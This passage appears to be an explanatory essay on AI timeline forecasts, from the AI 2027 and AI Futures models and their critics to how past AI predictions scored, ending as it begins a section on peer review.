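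Extrapolating in log-odds therefore assumes that the forecaster knows the ceiling. The *AI 2027* forecasters faced this problem with RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks on which a score can exceed 1. They assumed that scores would level off at 2.0, above their estimate of 1.5 for the best human. When titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, let a program choose the ceiling, the best fit had AI already close to its limit (*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, 2025). The forecasters correctly replied that this fit made no sense, since it levelled off at about 0.5 and known solutions score 1.0. But titotal also found that their simulation used a date they had set by judgement, not the fitted curve.

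### Models in which AI speeds up research

A straight extrapolation assumes that computation and research effort keep growing as before, and that AI itself adds nothing new. The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, drops both assumptions. At each step it combines human researchers, AI labour and computation for experiments to work out how much the software improves. Better software makes the AI more capable, which adds AI labour to the next step.

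The model has three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, which makes human programmers unnecessary. During the second, AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. It ends with the superhuman AI researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary too. In the third, AI improves itself, and it does so faster and faster only if its research taste improves quickly enough to make up for good ideas becoming harder to find.

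The model runs many times with different values for each uncertain quantity, and the spread of results is the forecast. Its weakest assumption is the strength of the feedback, on which there is very little data. According to its developers, only some of the values come from evidence and the rest are "intuitive guesses".

At first the model used METR's time horizons to decide when coding would be fully automated. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues moved most of the weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1:

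months left = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. That gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and an Automated Coder in about May 2028. But he also treated 1.04, from METR's trial with programmers, as a rough lower bound for the current uplift, and starting from that figure the wait is 44 months. Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of 4. With that figure and a doubling time of 3.5 months, which Lifland and colleagues derived from the same surveys, the wait is nine months. The forecasts differ by about three years because nobody can reliably measure how much AI helps a programmer.

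### How the group's dates moved

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Superhuman coder | about 2028 | 2030 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

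The milestones differ in difficulty. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as one that does the coding part of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, which is somewhat harder than being an Automated Coder. A superhuman AI researcher is harder still. The change between April and November was therefore larger than the forecast years alone show.

The scenario in *AI 2027* has superhuman coders arriving in March 2027. Its authors considered 2027 plausible, but their median forecasts were later. In January 2026, several newspapers mistakenly compared the scenario's date with the group's new medians. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects this mistake.

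The group's December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its earlier 2025 model had, mostly because it assumed AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The group said these changes to the model had shifted its views more than any new evidence about AI had.

By April the dates had moved earlier again, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons. METR's larger set of tasks showed faster growth, and new models had kept to the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Some researchers at AI companies had also repeated their predictions that automation was close. Kokotajlo was impressed enough by Opus 4.6 to lower the 80% horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one. In a simple extrapolation at four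 months per doubling, that change alone moves the date six months earlier.

The August update changed the dates only slightly. Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, and he became a little more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people choosing the inputs already have a date in mind. Lifland, for example, had looked at the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own values.

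### The update of 10 November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic implies a pace of 2 with AI and 1.2 without, so AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reached the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after the assessment. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development down.

They admit they had not expected this. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given a speed-up of 1.7 by November less than a 4% chance. They looked for the error but could not firmly conclude where it was.

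They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's own ratings of how far it has automated its research | late 2027 |
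| Staff estimates of their own productivity | mid-2028 |

The first row is the least convincing. Discarding runs that don't match the evidence is right if the model is sound and only its settings were uncertain. But if the model left something out, the remaining runs are just those with the most extreme settings, and they will keep accelerating too quickly. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to have a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later.

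The second row is harder to dismiss because it assumes no further acceleration. But it has to convert benchmark scores into a measure of research taste, which is much harder to test than coding. Most of the other rows also depend on METR's report or on Anthropic's figures about itself, so if those are wrong, the methods that rely on them will all be wrong too.

Forecasters have little reason to change their dates if they trust the low end of METR's range rather than its central estimate. At the low end, a pace of 1.3, the same division gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.2, which is what forecasters already believed in the spring. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reported an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that AI made researchers 1.6 times as productive, and calculated that overall progress was about 1.2 times as fast as a result.

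In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks much of the November shift in forecasts came from people who should have moved their dates months earlier.

The condition about a deliberate slowdown also matters, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for laboratories around the world to slow down voluntarily. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If laboratories do slow down, a superhuman researcher could arrive years later than forecast without showing that the forecast was wrong.

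### Few data points and many curves

In June 2025, titotal criticized the *AI 2027* timelines model for having too many adjustable parameters and too little data. METR's graph had 11 points at the time. A simplified version of one of the model's curves had six adjustable parameters, and the full version had nine.

His main target was the curve's shape. The forecasters gave about a 40% chance to growth in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time for infinitely many doublings is:

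4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035. titotal then fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's data. Both fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 the horizon was infinite on one and a few months on the other.

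Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding errors and withdrew one of their arguments for the curve. They still defended its general shape, arguing that moving from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks probably takes fewer new skills than moving from one-day to ten-day tasks. A reader of Todd's article gave a good reason to doubt this for tasks of more ordinary length. Junior programmers who can finish tasks lasting several weeks can't automatically plan a project lasting several years.

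They also argued that a model has to include important effects even when there is no data on them, and that theirs was the least bad available. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* partly defends them, arguing that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with the past. Leaving out the feedback from AI to research amounts to assuming that it is zero, which now looks wrong. But a commenter on the critique replied that if small changes in the settings move the result a lot, and people choose the settings by feel, they might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland accepted that he had probably, to some extent, tuned the settings to fit his beliefs.

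titotal ended with six curves that one could defend using the same data. They put an 80% horizon of a month and a half, the lower of the two thresholds for a superhuman coder, anywhere from mid-2026 to never. Later results rule some of them out. The 80% horizon rose from about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or one doubling every three and a half months. A month and a half is about 250 hours, so the curves that reached it in mid-2026 were almost certainly too steep. METR's original trend, which reached it in 2031, now looks too shallow. If the recent rate continues, the horizon will get there around the end of 2027. The data still can't show whether the rate itself is changing, which is what the disagreement was about.

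### Half right is a low bar

Few employers would accept an assistant that fails half the time. Todd puts the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 at one hour. Getting from there to a working month takes 7.4 doublings, instead of the 3.8 needed at 50% reliability. That would take 22 months instead of 11 if each doubling takes 89 days, and more than four years instead of about two if each takes 207 days.

The AI Futures Project's thresholds already use 80% success, so this objection applies more to people who read dates off METR's headline graph. The choice of tasks can matter more than the success rate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of four. A 20-fold difference is 4.3 doublings, or about 13 months of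 progress at METR's fast rate. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks. AI research includes both kinds of work, and nobody has worked out the proportions.

### Chips and power

Every fast trend in AI has relied on laboratories using several times more computation each year, and factories and power stations can't grow at that rate for long. If the first two doublings in the earlier example take four months each and the rest take eight, a month-long horizon arrives in 22 months instead of 15.

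Some of the recent growth may also consist of gains that would otherwise have come later. Todd points out that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, so it may be about five times as large, and that Anthropic can't repeat such a jump every few months. The price of renting chips used to fall by about 30% a year, but in early 2026 it rose by 30% in four months. The rise could mean that a chip shortage was starting to hold laboratories back, or that AI had become useful enough for customers to pay more for the same chip. Todd would count the second as a possible sign of acceleration.

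The AI Futures Model includes slower growth in computation, but its forecasts stay early because, in most of its runs, better software provides the majority of the progress towards AGI. A shortage of chips would also slow software progress, and the size of that effect is among the least certain numbers in the model.

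## How past forecasts scored

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they were still far from able to. In 2021 paid forecasters predicted that the best program would score 12.7% on a test of competition mathematics by June 2022, but a Google model scored 50.3%.

### How to score a forecast

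A forecast can get a score only if its question is resolvable, meaning that the wording sets a deadline and says who or what decides the answer. For yes-or-no questions, a common measure is the Brier score. If p is the stated probability, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she thinks an event has a 30% chance, saying 30% gives her an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 0%.

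One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because unlikely events sometimes happen. With many forecasts, we can check whether someone is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. Similarly, their 90% ranges should contain the answer about nine times out of ten. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) describes asking readers of his website for 90% ranges on how well an AI system would do in a programming contest by 2027. Their ranges were so narrow and so scattered that at most half can contain the answer, whatever it turns out to be.

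Even a long forecasting record can't be judged without a comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that getting 85% of questions right is no achievement if the questions were easy. The fairest test is to give several people the same questions and compare their scores.

### A 7% forecast with two possible scores

Todd says his worst forecast was about a Millennium Prize Problem. He gives his estimate as "a 7% chance by Dec 2027" and calls it "woefully off". He was probably answering a question put to the LEAP panel in August and September 2025, about whether AI would solve such a problem or substantially assist in solving it. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

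| Forecast for the end of 2027 | Brier score if the answer is yes | Brier score if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Dan Mayland, superforecaster: 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| Todd: 7% | 0.86 | 0.005 |
| Median LEAP expert: 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

If OpenAI's September 2026 proof is correct, and a correct proof is enough for a yes, all three forecasts were very poor. But Mayland, who also helps run the panel, told the Forecasting Research Institute that "solved" meant recognised by the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Clay institute waits two years after a solution is published before recognising it, so a yes by the end of 2027 required publication by the end of 2025. On Mayland's reading, the answer is no even if the proof is correct, and Todd's 7% was an excellent forecast.

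Todd's score changes by a factor of about 175 depending on how the question is read. LEAP's summary of the panel's reasoning shows that many of those who gave low probabilities had noticed the two-year rule, while those who gave high ones mostly wrote about how fast AI was improving, so the two groups were partly answering different questions. The 2030 question has the same problem. Clay took seven years to recognise the one solution it has accepted so far, and the same delay would put recognition of a Navier–Stokes solution in 2033. Mayland's 40% for 2030 would then score 0.16, although he had correctly suspected that AI was close.

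### Predictions that came due too early

In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music of real aesthetic value. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The chess prediction came true 29 years late. The theorem prediction came true 28 years late if the Robbins conjecture counts as important, and later still if it doesn't. Simon and Newell didn't specify who would judge the music.

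Simon's 1965 prediction about all human work was supposed to come true by 1985 and still hasn't. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would "substantially be solved". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he denied saying it.

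None of these predictions came with a probability. If Simon meant that full automation by 1985 was 90% likely, his score is 0.81, and if he meant 55%, it is 0.30. These predictions are also famous largely because they were wrong, so a history of AI forecasting that relies on quotations from Simon and Minsky makes the field look more reckless than it was. Most of the computer scientists in Michie's 1972 survey were far more cautious. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh studied five well-known predictions in detail, including the Dartmouth proposal and Kurzweil's, and concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement. Their sample has the same weakness, since they chose the five for being famous.

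Promises of driverless cars are harder to excuse, because they came from people who controlled the budgets. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Ford announced in 2016 that its cars without steering wheels would carry paying passengers in 2021, but in 2022 it stopped funding the company developing them. Elon Musk promised in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted a million robotaxis in 2020. Brin came closest, since Waymo opened its service in the Phoenix suburbs about three years after his deadline. All three companies gained from appearing to be ahead, so the dates they announced served partly as advertising.

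A LEAP question will test whether forecasters have become more careful about driverless cars, which provided an estimated 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Mayland forecast 2.2% for 2027, which is what three annual doublings would give. The median expert forecast was 7.3%, which requires the share to triple every year. Waymo's weekly rides grew by at least 60% in the ten months to February 2026, a little slower than doubling every year. If that continues and competitors stay small, the median expert forecast will have been too high.

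### Experts, non-experts and a misread column

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They reported that the most common prediction was 15 to 25 years ahead, and that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. People cited the second finding as proof that AI researchers have no special knowledge of AI's future.

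Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts contained a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reported that the public dataset had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was reached, whose possible entries included "expert authority", so experts who gave reasons for their dates were counted as non-experts. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec all appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was a mistake, and Armstrong recalculated the figures by profession.

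| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups' predictions differ considerably, although some groups contain very few. AGI researchers expected AI soonest, which is unsurprising, since few people devote a career to something they don't expect until the next century. The table can't show whether experts are more accurate, because most of the predicted dates haven't arrived. AI Impacts concludes from such collections that many of the predictions must be wrong, because their dates differ by about a century. It also finds that recent predictions look much like older ones, which suggests that new evidence has had little influence on them.

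### The 2021 contest on mathematics

The first large set of AI forecasts that anyone scored properly came from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for in August 2021. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays them for accuracy, predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be each June from 2022 to 2025.

*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares forecasts of AI benchmark scores with the results. On MATH, which Steinhardt's group compiled from school mathematics contest problems, the record was 6.9% when the forecasts were made. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and just over 50% by 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so progress expected to take four years took less than one. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. Scores on a benchmark for understanding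 short videos also improved somewhat faster than forecast. Progress was slower than forecast in recognising pictures altered to fool the program.

Google published the 50.3% result on the day the question closed. The record a day earlier was about 7%, so the 12.7% forecast would have been too high if the question had closed then. The size of the miss therefore depended on luck, but the forecasters were wrong to choose ranges that gave such a result almost no probability.

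Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter, but that wasn't the main problem. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety could enter any range, yet it gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would exceed 50% even by 2026. Steinhardt himself had thought the Hypermind forecasts too optimistic.

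Forecasts for the next year were more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) places the actual scores, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. The combined forecast on Metaculus was about as good, but Hypermind's forecasters again put MMLU far too low. Two questions are too few to establish that anyone is well calibrated, and the second contest was easier in one respect because everybody had just seen how fast scores could rise.

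A participant in the 2022 contests commented that he skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score months before the public did. People inside laboratories often have this advantage, which makes their successful short-term forecasts less impressive.

### The 2022 tournament

Also in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what later happened in AI.

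| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, the experts had a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95. Both scores are very bad, which matters more than the difference between them.

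The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about other technologies. For 2024, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So the experts' better record on AI may owe less to their knowledge than to a general tendency to expect rapid progress in their own fields, since AI happened to progress rapidly in those years.

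Over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that continued the existing trend. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly, which such formulas predict well. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant's, but no more accurate than the trend formula. Accuracy on these short-term questions was unrelated to views about the long-term dangers of AI, so we can't use the scores to judge whose long-term views to trust.

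### Forecasts made since 2025

LEAP's forecasters repeated the mistake in 2025. Only 23% of the experts expected the best models to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, forecast a score of 97% for 2030, and the score had already reached 94% by September 2026. Part of that rise came from Epoch AI repairing faulty problems, which no forecaster could have allowed for.

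On the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, the median expert forecast in late 2025 was 14% for the end of 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than forecast. The section had only 15 problems, so the experts had in effect forecast two correct answers for the end of 2026, and GPT-5.2 got five. A reader pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to what models could already solve. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025, or eight problems. The forecast was too low on either figure, but a gap of three to six problems on one small test is weaker evidence than a five-year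 error suggests.

Forecasts of the time horizon at 80% success were closer. LEAP's three groups expected between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR first put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, which exceeds only the public's forecast of 3 hours. The four-hour figure that Naam uses exceeds all three forecasts.

A different group did much better. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest about the year ahead. Most had some experience in AI, usually no more than five years. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

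| Measure at the end of 2025 | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
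| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The overestimate, on SWE-bench Verified, may not have been the forecasters' fault, because the benchmark's faulty tests probably made 88% impossible to achieve without memorised answers. The FrontierMath forecast looks less remarkable because o3 raised the record to 24% while people could still submit forecasts.

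The forecasters did worse on questions that were not about benchmarks. The survey's revenue figure was several months out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. The forecasters also estimated whether OpenAI would raise its official rating for each of three dangers from its models. Their median probabilities were 60%, 30% and 65%, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. A fourth question could not be scored because OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of dangers partway through the year.

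People who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate on these questions than people who expected it later.

### Forecasters who grade themselves

The AI Futures Project has graded *AI 2027* against events. Todd cites its estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, so a year of the scenario's progress has taken 13 to 17 months. At that pace, the superhuman coders forecast for March 2027 would arrive between about May 2027 and January 2028. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It put the leading company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

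Naam judges the scenario much more harshly because he compares it with how AI performs on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. He argues that it greatly overestimates the length of the tasks AI can complete there, and that at OpenAI the gap between forecast and performance widened between June and October 2026. Both gradings can be right, since the scenario has predicted benchmark scores and sales fairly well, but Naam's evidence is more relevant to its central claim, which is about AI taking over research.

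On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has reviewed them every January since. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given year, such as his prediction that no robot would be as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. Such a prediction can fail only if progress is faster than he expected, so a long run of successes shows that Brooks avoided hype but not that he knew when things would happen. Grading the predictions also leaves room for judgement. Brooks predicted that AI's next big thing after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. ChatGPT appeared a month before that period began, but he counted the prediction as correct because the technology became important in 2023.

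The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes ten predictions for the coming year. In the last set it graded, two were right, five partly right and three wrong. The success rate is 20% if the partly right predictions count as wrong, and 70% if they count as right. The predictions come without probabilities, so we can't say whether two out of ten is poor. If each had a 20% chance of coming true, two out of ten is what we should expect.

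Cotra's predictions for 2026 avoid this problem. In January she chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and five with about a 20% chance. If she is well calibrated, AI should manage about five of the ten:

5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5

In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra reviewed her forecasts in mid-August. Models had clearly met two of them by finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. She thought they could probably also make a simple story game, and that they had met her prediction about writing a publishable mathematics paper "in spirit", although they still explain their proofs badly. Organising a wedding for 100 guests was far beyond them. Cotra concludes that milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than she expected. However, two to four successes by August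 is compatible with her original probabilities, which implied five by December. Two AI models helped her with the grading, and one at first counted a success in video that she rejected.

### Forecasts that look wrong before they are due

The researchers' median date of about 2054 for solving a famous mathematics problem seems to be the worst forecast of all, but it left some room for an early solution. Suppose the researchers thought the chance was the same every year, and that it would add up to 50% after 30 years. They would then have given this much to the first three years, up to the end of 2027:

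1 − 0.5^(3/30) ≈ 7%

This is the same as Todd's estimate, although "2054" sounds much worse than "7% by 2027". If the proof holds and is counted from its release date, both forecasts should get the same bad score.

A few people did expect it. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. Reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. His date was about two months too early, and a different company announced the proof. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, with a correct prediction in July 2025 that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute had said that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems. Mayland's 40% forecast for 2030 was double the experts'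 median because he gave Hassabis's statement more weight than anything else.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* grades Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report. It argues that the report's main premise, that progress would come from computation, was right, but that its AGI date in the 2050s is about twenty years too late. AGI by Cotra's definition hasn't arrived, so this verdict on her date relies on newer forecasts and will be wrong if they are.

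### Errors by group and by subject

| Group | Benchmarks and mathematics | Physical world | Economy and work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and other experts | Too cautious: 8.6% for Olympiad gold by 2025 | Possibly too optimistic: 7.3% of ride-hailing trips driverless in 2027 | Too cautious: about 4% of work tasks AI-assisted by the end of 2025, against 5.7% |
| Superforecasters | More cautious still: 2.3% for the same medal | No answer yet: one forecasts 2.2% of trips | Too cautious: $90 billion in revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, against $100 billion by July |
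| Company leaders | Slightly too optimistic: Navier–Stokes by mid-2026 | Years too optimistic about driverless cars | Too optimistic: 90% of code by September 2025 |
| Public | Too cautious: a 3-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 | No scored forecast | No separate score |

The last entry for company leaders is Dario Amodei's March 2025 forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, AI was writing over 80% of the code at his company, and surely much less elsewhere.

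A forecast's accuracy seems to depend at least as much on its subject as on who makes it. Similar company leaders were nearly right about mathematics but badly wrong about self-driving cars. A mathematics model can attempt thousands of problems in a day, whereas a taxi company needs vehicles, permits and several years of safe driving. The columns also cover different decades, so some of the contrast may reflect faster progress in AI since 2024.

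### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated how fast AI would progress over the 18 months to October 2026, and that superforecasters and the public made the largest errors. He is right about most groups' forecasts of benchmarks and revenue. The main exception is the AI Digest respondents, because several of their benchmark forecasts were accurate or too high.

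His explanation for his errors is convincing. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. On Epoch AI's index, the midpoint between the old pace of 8 points a year and the new pace of 15 is 11.5, about a quarter below the pace that followed. Forecasting the midpoint was reasonable at the time and would have looked wise if progress had slowed.

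The misses are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon all rose as laboratories became better at training models to reason. A forecaster who underestimated that one development would have been wrong on all three. Todd counts five formal forecasts of his own, and the results of three fell within his stated ranges. LEAP forecasters give 25th and 75th percentiles, and the result should fall between them half the time. If Todd's ranges are of this kind, three out of five is what we would expect from a well-calibrated forecaster, though both misses were large and in the same direction.

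The Forecasting Research Institute wrote the LEAP questions, so Todd couldn't choose wording that suited him. He did choose which results to discuss, and most of them concern software, where AI has improved fastest. He also has a stake in the conclusion, because he publishes a newsletter about AGI and argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. His candid admission that he was too cautious strengthens that case.

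He judges company leaders' forecasts too kindly. He says that what they promise in six months takes six to eighteen, so a forecast can be wrong by a factor of three and still count as correct. He also doesn't score a full list of their statements, and leaders make so many that some are bound to look accurate later.

Todd and nearly everyone he compares himself with correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

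## How the research community decides that something is known

A research claim becomes an accepted finding gradually, as other researchers check it, build on it and stop arguing about it. Usually nobody formally rules on it, though someone has to rule on whether a forecast came true. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, went through all these stages of acceptance.

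### From an experiment to a preprint

In June 2017 eight researchers, mostly at Google, described the transformer in a paper called *Attention Is All You Need*. On a standard test of English-to-German translation, the transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human translations. The best earlier system had scored more than two points lower.

Such a comparison can expose methods that don't improve on anything, but it doesn't show whether the systems were compared fairly. Researchers often spend weeks tuning their own system and much less time tuning the old one. Also in 2017, Gábor Melis and colleagues gave several language-model designs the same amount of automatic tuning, and the old LSTM design beat newer ones that had supposedly overtaken it.

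The next step is ablation, or removing or shrinking one part of a system at a time to see which parts matter. The transformer has several "attention heads", each of which learns which other words to consult when it processes a word. With one head instead of eight, its score fell by 0.9 BLEU points. Ablation identifies parts that do nothing. But if two parts do the same job, removing either one will change little, and both will wrongly seem unimportant. The result also applies only to models of the size tested. The 2017 paper could not show that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured that growth eight years later.

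The researchers then posted a preprint, a version that anyone can read before reviewers have approved it. Most AI preprints appear on arXiv, an online archive whose volunteer moderators check that a paper is on topic and looks like research, but not that it is correct. Readers sometimes find errors quickly. In June 2023 a preprint claimed that GPT-4 could answer every question in a test set from MIT's courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. Within days, three MIT students found questions in the published data that nobody could answer because information was missing. The program had also kept prompting GPT-4 until its answer matched the recorded one. The authors withdrew the paper.

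This kind of checking depends on readers having time. According to The Insider, arXiv received 40,363 papers in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and submissions to its AI section had grown more than sixfold. Since October, arXiv has limited each author to two submissions a month. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors also risk a year's suspension for submitting unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist.

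### Two committees, the same papers

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, especially NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. About three reviewers read each paper, the authors reply, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, recommends a decision. ICLR's organisers write that reviewers judge whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether the finding is new and important. The organisers call the first judgement mostly objective and the second entirely subjective. Reviewers can catch missing comparisons and old ideas presented as new, but they seldom rerun experiments, so they will usually miss a bug in the code.

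NeurIPS has twice measured how much whether a paper is accepted depends on who reviews it. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second.

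| | 2014 | 2021 |
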